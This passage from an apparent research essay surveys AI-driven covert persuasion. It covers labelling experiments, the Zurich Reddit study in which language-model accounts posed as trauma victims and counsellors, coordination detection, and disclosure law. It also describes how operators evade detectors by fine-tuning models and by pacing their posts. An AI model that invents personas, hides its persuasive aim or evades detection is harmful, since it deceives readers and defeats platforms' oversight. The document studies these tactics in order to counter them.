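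A persona account in a private chat would have to accept the same handicap, because producing 300 well-sourced words in a second would show that it was a machine. It wouldn't have to on a forum, where long comments are normal and nobody knows how long they took to write. Even with the handicap, the model was as persuasive as a trained debating champion, and a sponsor can run thousands of copies of it.

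This evidence does not show that the changes in opinion last. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over several months. The same researchers also tested whether persuasion could get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, neither the AI conversations nor the fundraiser conversations had a detectable effect on donations. This fading may matter little to a sponsor who wants a single purchase, but it matters more to a party that starts campaigning a year before an election.

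### Labels that say "AI"

If disguise helps a model persuade, removing the disguise should make it less persuasive. Researchers have mostly tested this by telling people that a machine wrote the text.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message from GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some messages were labeled as written by an expert AI model, some as written by a human policy expert, and the rest had no label. The messages shifted support by 9.7 points on average. The group with the AI label moved almost exactly as much as the group with no label. It moved about one point less than the group with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. Nearly everyone in the AI group believed the label.

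Conversations gave the same result. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o tried to talk 955 people out of conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs. It reduced belief equally well whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as an "expert". In comments afterwards, 45 percent of the "expert" group clearly took it for a human and 21 percent suspected an AI, but excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

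Some studies did find that people rate messages lower when they are labelled as machine-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were attributed to an AI instead of a human, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages labelled as machine-written. These studies asked people what they thought of a message, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured whether the message changed their opinions. People can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion.

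So hiding machine authorship seems to add little or nothing to persuasion, at least for factual arguments. Gallegos and colleagues warn that the result might differ for text that relies on personal experience, which none of their messages did. Dana's post relies entirely on personal experience, so a label would probably reduce its persuasiveness much more.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

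The effect of hiding a chatbot's aim is a separate question. In late July 2026, for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which the *Science* study had found strong effects and gave the chatbot that study's most effective instructions. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the information on the participant's screen varied.

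Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group that saw no notice. It rose by 13.1 points in a second group, which saw a prominent label before and throughout the chat saying that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions: the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order not to reveal its aim. Support in that group rose by 6.3 points.

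The plain label probably failed because 98 percent or more of people knew they had talked to a chatbot even without it. They were less aware of what the chatbot was trying to do. People who had seen the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, as Friestad and Wright's account of advertising predicts, though they were hardly any angrier.

On these figures, the chatbot was about twice as persuasive when people couldn't see its instructions. This is the best evidence so far that persuasion works better when its aim is hidden, but the result is hard to interpret. All three groups had read that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even the first group knew that someone wanted to persuade them. The third group learned something more specific and more damning, including an order to conceal, which an honest campaign that discloses its purpose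 wouldn't have given. People may have been reacting partly to the discovery of a trick, in which case an ordinary notice of persuasive intent would do less. The researchers revealed all the instructions together, so they can't separate the instructions' effects.

The labels in the e-book experiment had much less effect, perhaps because they didn't reveal the chatbot's tactics. People seem to resist persuasion better when they know what to watch for.

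People who doubt a speaker's loyalties are also persuaded less, though they can still be persuaded. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to talk them out of it. Some participants first read a warning that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed, next to a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. This warning reduced the change in belief by 28 percent. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34 percent of those who saw no warning abandoned it altogether, compared with 22 percent of those who saw one.

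The chatbot in that experiment had instructions to be truthful and was defending the view of most economists, so the warning made people worse informed. Suspicion of planted reviews similarly leads shoppers to discount honest ones. People adjust how far they follow a source when they know or suspect it has an interest, but they sometimes adjust when they shouldn't.

### When people do the writing themselves

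A writing assistant can influence people without addressing them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set it to favour one side without telling the participants.

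People wrote posts that leaned towards their assistant's view of social media, whether it was favourable or critical, and their answers to a later survey about their own views moved the same way. Most of them did not notice that the assistant had an opinion. They could reject any suggestion, and some of the influence on the posts may have been due to laziness, since accepting a sentence is easier than composing one, but laziness doesn't explain the survey answers.

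In later experiments on other issues, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, did not noticeably reduce the shift. This seems to conflict with the result on disclosed instructions. One possible reason is that people can treat a chatbot's claims as somebody else's when they argue with it, but make a claim themselves when they accept a suggested sentence. If so, disclosure will work less well on influence that feels like help.

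### The Zurich experiment

The experiments described so far took place in surveys, where people had agreed to take part in research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tried covert persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part, using r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta".

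The researchers used language models to run 34 accounts and did not disclose that any of them were automated. For each post, the models generated 16 replies, and another model picked one to publish after a random delay. In one version of the experiment, software first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The accounts' claimed identities included a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Reddit removed many of the accounts during the experiment, leaving 13 by the end. The moderators said the accounts posted about 1,700 comments in total.

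The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* claimed that the models won deltas at three to six times the rate of human commenters. If that is right, the models were highly persuasive in a place where people could stop reading at any time. But the comparison favored the models, because the software published the best of 16 attempts, while the human commenters included people who dashed off a single line. A delta is also a public gesture made on the day, and nobody checked what the posters believed a month later. Because all the accounts were covert, with no openly artificial ones for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the invented lives won any deltas that the arguments alone wouldn't have won.

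The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had finished, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Members objected that nobody had asked for their consent, that the forum banned undisclosed bots, and that the accounts had impersonated victims of trauma. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers withdrew the draft and decided not to publish.

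In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed an archive of the comments that Reddit let the moderators release. The archive contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, with a median length of 226 words. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and had people check samples of its work. In 43 percent of the comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma. About 65 percent appealed to personal experience and 75 percent to outside sources such as laws or studies. Nearly all (93 percent) disagreed with or corrected the poster, though most also conceded something.

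Earlier studies of the same forum found that most human counter-arguments claim no authority, so the bots' heavy use of both evidence and supposed experience was unusual. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the bots with people replying in the same threads, or test which tactics won deltas. Their analysis still adds to the survey experiments, in which models persuaded best with facts. When researchers deployed models on a real forum and rewarded success, the models also invented many experiences.

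Reddit caught many of the experiment's accounts, but members of a forum devoted to careful argument debated the rest for four months without exposing the experiment. They learned about it because the researchers told them, which a sponsor of hidden persuasion would not do.

### One false vote

Coordinated accounts can also influence people without making an argument, by making something look popular. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013) on a news site where users vote one another's comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly chose a few thousand of 101,281 new comments and gave each one a single false vote, up or down, as soon as it appeared.

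The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32 percent more likely to vote it up. The effect accumulated, and those comments ended up with ratings 25 percent higher on average than comments the researchers had left alone. False downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to correct them.

The comments that received a vote were chosen at random, so their quality can't explain the difference. A single vote was enough to produce it, and a sponsor creating synthetic consensus with fifty accounts could cast fifty. Users seemed to resist unfair criticism but not unearned praise, which favours a company promoting its own capsule over one attacking a rival's.

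The experiment measured votes, though, and voting for a comment isn't the same as believing it. The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics or general news. The site had no way to tell users that the first vote was false, so the study shows the effect of a hidden false signal but not how much of that effect would remain if users learned about it.

### How many people campaigns reach

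A campaign's total effect depends on how many people it reaches and how far it moves each of them. Suppose one voter in a thousand has a long conversation with a persona account and moves by 12.9 points, like the participants in the 2026 study. The average shift across all voters is about 0.013 points, falling to 0.002 once the effect has faded. To move the average by one point before the effect fades, the campaign would need to hold such conversations with about 78 voters in every thousand.

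Participants in the experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain long, fact-heavy political discussions with an AI outside a survey. According to the 2026 study, exposure to online content also varies far more than its persuasiveness does. A message's total effect will therefore usually depend more on how many people see it than on how persuasive it is.

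The best-studied real campaign is the one Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016, using posts written by people. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched the survey answers of about 1,500 American Twitter users with the posts in their feeds. In the last month before the election, these users could have seen an average of four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. The Russian posts went mostly to strong Republicans, who needed little persuading to vote for Trump. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

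This result makes a large effect through Twitter unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the campaign had no effect. A sample of 1,500 is too small to detect a tiny shift, and the study did not cover Facebook or Instagram, where the agency was also active.

It isn't clear that language models help influence operations find an audience. In *Cheap Tricks* (2025), Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, examined nine influence operations, including Russian and Chinese ones. It found that they had widely adopted AI tools but used them mainly to produce low-quality material that few real people engaged with. Anthropic likewise found that most of the content in the operations it disrupted drew little engagement from real people. That content was often fluent, so poor writing can't fully explain the low engagement.

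The clearest comparison of a campaign before and after it adopted AI concerns DCWeekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. Morgan Wack and colleagues found in *Generative propaganda* (2025) that the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it began using OpenAI's models in 2023. In a survey experiment, readers found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones, so the site had apparently cut its costs without losing quality. But the survey gave people the articles to read, and getting people to read them is the hardest step for a propagandist. The study therefore doesn't show how many more people the additional articles persuaded.

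### The case for doubt

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier make the sceptical case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), arguing that a shortage of misleading content never limited its influence. Anyone who wants false stories can already find more than they could read, and most people see few because they prefer mainstream news or no news at all. Producing more false stories, or writing them better, changes little unless demand changes. The three also doubt the power of personalised messages, which still have to reach their targets and hold their attention.

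Parts of the sceptics' argument have held up. Personalisation has turned out to add very little, and the campaigns that Graphika and Anthropic examined fit the idea that attention is the scarce resource. The sceptics were writing before the experiments of 2025 and 2026, which leave little doubt that a model can change someone's opinion once a conversation has begun, but their argument doesn't depend on models being weak persuaders.

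One reply is that slow influence is hard to measure. Almost every experiment tests one message or one conversation, while Schroeder and colleagues worry about personas that stay in a community for months. Repeated contact might renew an effect before it fades, but nobody has shown this, and Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study lists it as a question for future research. For now, the evidence suggests that a single conversation's effect fades so quickly that a sponsor would have to keep paying for new conversations rather than rely on influence accumulating.

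Another reply is that the record contains only the campaigns that somebody caught. Investigators may find the careless operators and miss the skilled ones, and the Zurich accounts show that this is possible. This is a fair objection to any claim that covert campaigns never work, but it isn't evidence that they often do, because the record would look the same whether there were unseen successes or none. The objection is also weaker for large political campaigns. To shift a national election, a campaign would have to reach millions of people, and the more people it reaches, the more likely it is that someone will trace it. The objection is stronger for commercial persuasion, because one well-placed reply in each of a thousand threads could sell a lot of capsules without anything going viral.

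A third reply is that models have improved since most of these campaigns ran. That is true, and their advantage over elite debaters is new. But Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points to its persuasiveness, a smaller effect than developers got by changing how they refined a model of the same size. A more persuasive model also still needs an audience, and the operators in Anthropic's 2026 cases had a strong model but mostly reached no one beyond themselves.

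The sceptics' argument is weakest when people seek out the persuader. Their account of demand fits political stories that most people don't want, but someone who asks a chatbot for help sleeping wants a recommendation. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and many use them to write, shop or look things up. A sponsor that can influence those answers doesn't need to win anyone's attention. The writing assistants and the chatbot that sold e-books both influenced people who were trying to get something done. To influence a chatbot's answers, a sponsor would need either the cooperation of the company running it or planted content that gets past that company. Most of the covert campaigns that investigators have exposed had neither, so their poor results are little evidence of how well this approach would work.

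## Which remedies fit which harm

If spam and covert persuasion are different harms, a measure that stops one should often fail to stop the other. If the sleep forum charged ten cents a post, the pharmacy spammer, who put a link in several thousand threads, would owe several hundred dollars for the evening, probably more than the links earn. The company behind Dana would owe ten cents, which is probably too little to deter it.

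Disclosure has the opposite weakness. The American CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets companies send unsolicited bulk email if they identify themselves truthfully, give a postal address and let people opt out. An email that meets these conditions still takes up the recipient's time. If Dana's post were as truthful about its source, readers would know that the company had invented her.

### Judging the text

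A forum can filter posts by quality or by whether a machine wrote them. Quality filters work against the pharmacy link and much slop. But they would keep Dana's post, as they would the planted sentences in the Cornell test, and remove clumsier honest replies.

Detectors of machine-written text look more promising, and they have improved. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that detectors rarely flag human writing but sometimes miss machine text that imitates a real author. Sponsors have good reason to produce such text. *When Detection Fails* (2025) assumes that they will fine-tune a model (train it further) on real social media posts so that it picks up their style, and will keep it private. Machine-written posts became much harder to detect under those conditions.

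Even a perfect detector of machine text would not identify covert persuasion, because machine authorship isn't what makes persuasion covert. A forum that banned machine text would lose the honest advice of the woman who had a model tidy her notes, and the company could still get Dana past the detector by hiring a human copywriter.

### Accounts that act together

Investigators have had more success comparing accounts with each other. They look for shared timing, such as the French agency's 70 sites publishing the same story within three minutes, and shared infrastructure, such as a common internet address or hosting setup. They also look for unrelated accounts that take up the same themes together. Careless operators also leave repeated text and instructions to the model in their published articles, and *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines one AI-driven campaign for both.

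Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, explain that campaigns leave such patterns because the people who post for them usually don't care about the cause, and their employer can't easily check how hard they work. So they copy and paste, and they post during office hours. The researchers linked two accounts whenever both had posted or reposted exactly the same message within a minute. They tested this method on campaigns that Twitter had exposed, and on one by the South Korean secret service that Twitter had missed. On average, the method found 74 percent of a campaign's accounts. For the Russian Internet Research Agency's American campaign, it found more than 80 percent and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of ordinary American users.

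A method that catches 80% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary users makes many mistakes on a large platform. If a million accounts include a thousand fakes, it catches 800 of them and flags about 10,000 innocent people. Investigators can narrow down the flagged accounts, because the fake accounts formed large connected groups and the ordinary users mostly did not. Schoch and colleagues call their method a first step.

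The data also come from before language models made copying unnecessary. Operators have become more careful in other ways. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. They also post more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones go quiet for a long stretch each day, as if their owners were asleep. The company, a contractor that does this kind of detection, says 86 percent of the accounts its models flagged were covert, and that the models found 83 percent of the covert accounts they should have. But it left out accounts that never mention Russia, China or Ukraine, which are presumably the hardest to find.

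An account that has to post slowly and go quiet overnight to pass as human is less useful to its sponsor. Schroeder and colleagues accept that detection won't stop every campaign and say the aim should be making campaigns more expensive and more likely to be exposed. They want platforms to scan continuously for unusual coordination, with public audits, and to let users hide posts that score as likely swarm activity.

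### Finding a campaign in a stream of posts

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026, *PLOS ONE*) combines the two approaches. It starts with a detector that judges single messages, then looks at where the messages it flags cluster.

1. The study used GPT to write artificial messages and mixed them into real social media data, so the right answers were known.
2. It compared several detectors on individual messages. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that researchers often adapt for sorting text, did best.
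3. It added up the detector's results by time, user and topic, and looked for concentrations, which it calls micro-campaigns.
4. It applied the method to real posts from the 2024 American presidential election.

The study clearly detected the planted campaigns. In the election data, it found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics.

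Some invented figures show why it helps to add up a detector's flags across many posts. Suppose a detector flags 70 percent of machine-written posts and mistakenly flags 5 percent of human ones. That is too unreliable to justify removing any one post. In an hour with 200 human posts, the detector will flag about ten, give or take three. If a campaign writes 40 of the 200, the detector will flag about 36, which is almost impossible by chance. But if the only machine-written post is Dana's, it will flag between ten and eleven on average, and nobody will notice the difference. An earlier paper, *Lost in Transformation* (Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, 2023), found the same limit. Unreliable classifiers could still find campaigns, provided that a large amount of artificial content spread at the same time.

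The election result is harder to interpret than the planted test because the correct answers weren't known. Some of the increase in machine-written text in 2024 could have come from honest people who had started using ChatGPT. Forty forum members who polish their English with a model would also produce about 36 flags. Clustering by user and topic makes an innocent explanation less likely but doesn't identify a sponsor.

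### Real people acting together

Genuine movements also coordinate. Schoch and colleagues tested their method on #allesindenArm, a German campaign in which influencers and ordinary users encouraged one another to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Its members copied one another about as little as randomly chosen users did, so the method easily distinguished them from astroturfers.

That is reassuring, but it is only one campaign, and its participants wrote personal messages. A detector can find coordination, but it can't determine whether anyone concealed it. If a union publicly asked 5,000 members to post the same sentence at noon, the posts would look much more suspicious, even though nobody had hidden anything. The ten magnesium customers who agreed in a private chat to answer every thread are misleading readers, but they might produce a fainter pattern.

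Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to train their swarms to imitate the statistics of real grassroots movements, which would make detectors more likely to miss swarms and to flag real movements. They also warn that people could discredit genuine opponents by calling them bots. A coordination score seems like reasonable grounds for an investigation, but not for a ban without other evidence.

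Coordination detection can help against both spam and hidden persuasion. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger et al., 2026) describes an investigation in which European public broadcasters examined at least 17.5 million comments under their own Facebook and Instagram posts and found political campaigns, bot-driven hate speech and commercial spam. The same approach can catch all three because each needs many posts, but it will miss hidden persuasion that doesn't come in bulk.

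### What the law makes sponsors reveal

Lawmakers have mostly relied on disclosure, though they disagree about what people should disclose. Each of the main rules covers one or two of the five facts a sponsor can hide.

| Rule | What it brings into the open | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | The machine, when an automated account seeks a sale or a vote | The sponsor, and accounts that people run by hand |
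| US fake-review rule | False speakers and insiders, by banning them or requiring disclosure | Political persuasion |
| US endorsement guides | The sponsor's tie to the person recommending a product | Political persuasion |
| EU political advertising regulation | The sponsor and the political aim | Commercial persuasion |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | The machine | The sponsor and the aim |

California's law has been in force since July 2019. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, nobody may try to sell people something or influence their vote by using a bot that misleads them about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot escapes liability. LegiList's summary, *AB 410* (2025), defines a bot as an automated account with no person behind all or almost all of its posts. If an employee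 pastes in the model's text by hand, Dana's account is probably not a bot. If software runs her account, the company can comply by writing "bot" on her profile, without giving its own name. The Assembly passed a bill to extend the disclosure duty to all bots, but a committee has held it since 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

The Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews fits Dana much better. The FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law, issued it in August 2024. The rule forbids businesses to write or buy reviews and testimonials attributed to people who don't exist. *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* (2025) adds that businesses may not use praise from insiders without disclosing the connection, pass off a website they control as an independent reviewer, or buy followers and views from bots.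 Of the five rules, this one comes closest to covering synthetic consensus, through its ban on fake followers. The FTC's older endorsement guides, last revised in 2023, interpret the general ban on deceptive advertising. Under these guides, a paid fan should disclose the payment even if his praise is sincere.

Enforcement has been light. On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, which Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025) calls its first step in enforcing the Consumer Review Rule. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) says the letters, which were not findings of guilt, mention companies that paid employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, and reviews from people who had never used the product. In the same month, according to DLA Piper (2025), the FTC took the very rare step of cancelling its own settlement with Rytr, a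 company that sold AI writing tools. The FTC had accused Rytr of offering a tool that filled reviews with details the user had never supplied. The cancellation leaves the business that posts the review, rather than the maker of the tool, as the main target.

The EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. A paid political message must carry a label and name its sponsor, and an accompanying notice must state the amount paid and any election the message concerns. A party that paid for a persona account to praise its candidate would have to disclose the payment. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply. This removed many labelled messages but probably few covert ones.

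Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, unless that is obvious, and generated content to carry a machine-readable mark. Anyone who publishes machine-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing systems more time to add the mark. Experiments on "AI" labels give little reason to expect these notices to make factual arguments less persuasive.

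None of the five rules includes a general requirement for sponsors to disclose coordination. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer, because it requires large platforms to assess the risk of coordinated manipulation every year and to give approved researchers access to data, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*. The United States has no equivalent. Its Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to write binding rules on AI-generated campaign content, and its ban on misrepresentation applies to candidates and their agents, not to foreign states or firms that run personas from abroad.

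### Sponsors who ignore the rules

One objection is that the people who most need to disclose won't. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of the bill to widen the state's bot law, says that bad actors probably would not identify their bots, but that labels on the other bots would teach people how common bots are. That may be true, but people might also start to assume that unlabelled accounts are human, which would help Dana.

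A better reply is that a disclosure rule lets the authorities punish the party that paid. The contractor who runs Dana can close and reopen under another name, but the capsule company has a brand, a bank account and a product on the shelves. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) notes that the FTC can take violations of its review rule straight to federal court. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, so a thousand posts like Dana's could in theory cost the company $53 million. Even a small chance of that should worry a company that makes a few dollars on each bottle. The authorities would have to find out who paid, but employees and contractors know who ordered the posts, and some of them will eventually fall out with the company and may report it.

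This works less well in politics, where the client often stays unknown, as in the Malaysian case. A foreign ministry won't pay a fine, and American prosecutors have had to pursue foreign bot farms case by case under laws on sanctions and money laundering. Schroeder and colleagues would therefore pressure the platforms, which profit when fake accounts inflate their figures. Platforms that failed to comply could lose access to advertising markets and app stores.

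### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also do harm when people comply. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had 147 people play a game with jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more the closer they came to its value. Advisers examined the jars up close and passed on a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator guessed high. Only some of the estimators paired with the second group learned of their adviser's incentive.

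Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average, and their estimators guessed about $14. When advisers had a hidden conflict, they suggested about $20 on average and the estimators guessed about $17. When the estimators knew about the conflict, the advisers suggested about $24 on average and the estimators guessed about $18. These estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. They earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict, and their advisers earned more.

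Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. An adviser who expects people to discount his advice may exaggerate to compensate, as the pharmacist with the commission would. He may also feel that people who have been warned can look after themselves.

The result is a serious problem for disclosure rules for influencers and doctors, who usually have some scruples that disclosure could weaken. It matters less for Dana, since a company that invents a nurse has no such scruples. Disclosure rules can also deter conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict tended to avoid it if they would have to disclose it.

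### Proving that someone is a person

If platforms checked everybody's identity, one enthusiast could not run fifty accounts. But many people have good reasons to hide their names. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that banned anonymous campaign leaflets. The state had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 under that law for handing out leaflets against a school tax without her name on them. She signed some of them "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", which made one woman sound like several and is a small example of synthetic consensus.

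From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify their users' identities. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million people from one company's sites, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the law down. The country's secret service tried to influence that year's elections with covert accounts.

*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, describes how a newer proposal could limit the number of accounts without naming anyone.

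1. The woman who can't sleep goes to an issuer, such as a government office, and shows that she is a real person who hasn't already had a credential from it.
2. The issuer gives her a digital credential, which she keeps on her phone.
3. When she joins the forum, her phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that she holds a valid credential without showing which one.
4. The phone also gives the forum a code that stays the same each time she visits, so she can't open a second account. Other sites get different codes, so they can't compare notes about her.

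The forum learns only that she is one person. Even if the forum and the issuer worked together, they could not connect her posts to her name.

Proof of personhood would make a thousand personas expensive, because the sponsor would need a thousand people, but not impossible, since people short of money might rent out their credentials. Readers could count the voices in a thread more accurately. They still could not find out who was paying the posters, because the paid nurse would pass the check, as would an employee who used her own credential to post as Dana.

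### Rules in the hands of a government

Someone has to issue the credentials and enforce the disclosure rules, and governments are sometimes sponsors themselves. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. Allowing several issuers would reduce that danger but let one person collect a credential from each. Schroeder and colleagues warn that badly written mandates could let officials punish selected platforms. They propose that detectors check whether accounts are authentic and independent, rather than whether their opinions are true, so that no official has to decide what counts as misinformation. This removes one opportunity for abuse, but someone still has to decide which accounts to investigate.

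In January 2026 the US Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, which The Regulatory Review says include bot disclosure laws such as California's.

Russia's law on "foreign agents" shows how a government can turn a disclosure rule against its critics. It began in 2012 as a rule nominally about sponsors, requiring politically active organisations with foreign funding to register. The government later extended it to journalists and other individuals, who had to put a notice on everything they published, including personal posts on social media. Since 2022 it has applied to anyone the authorities consider to be under foreign influence, even if they have received no money. A rule that depends on payment at least gives unpaid critics a defence, which they lose once the government can infer a sponsor from their opinions.
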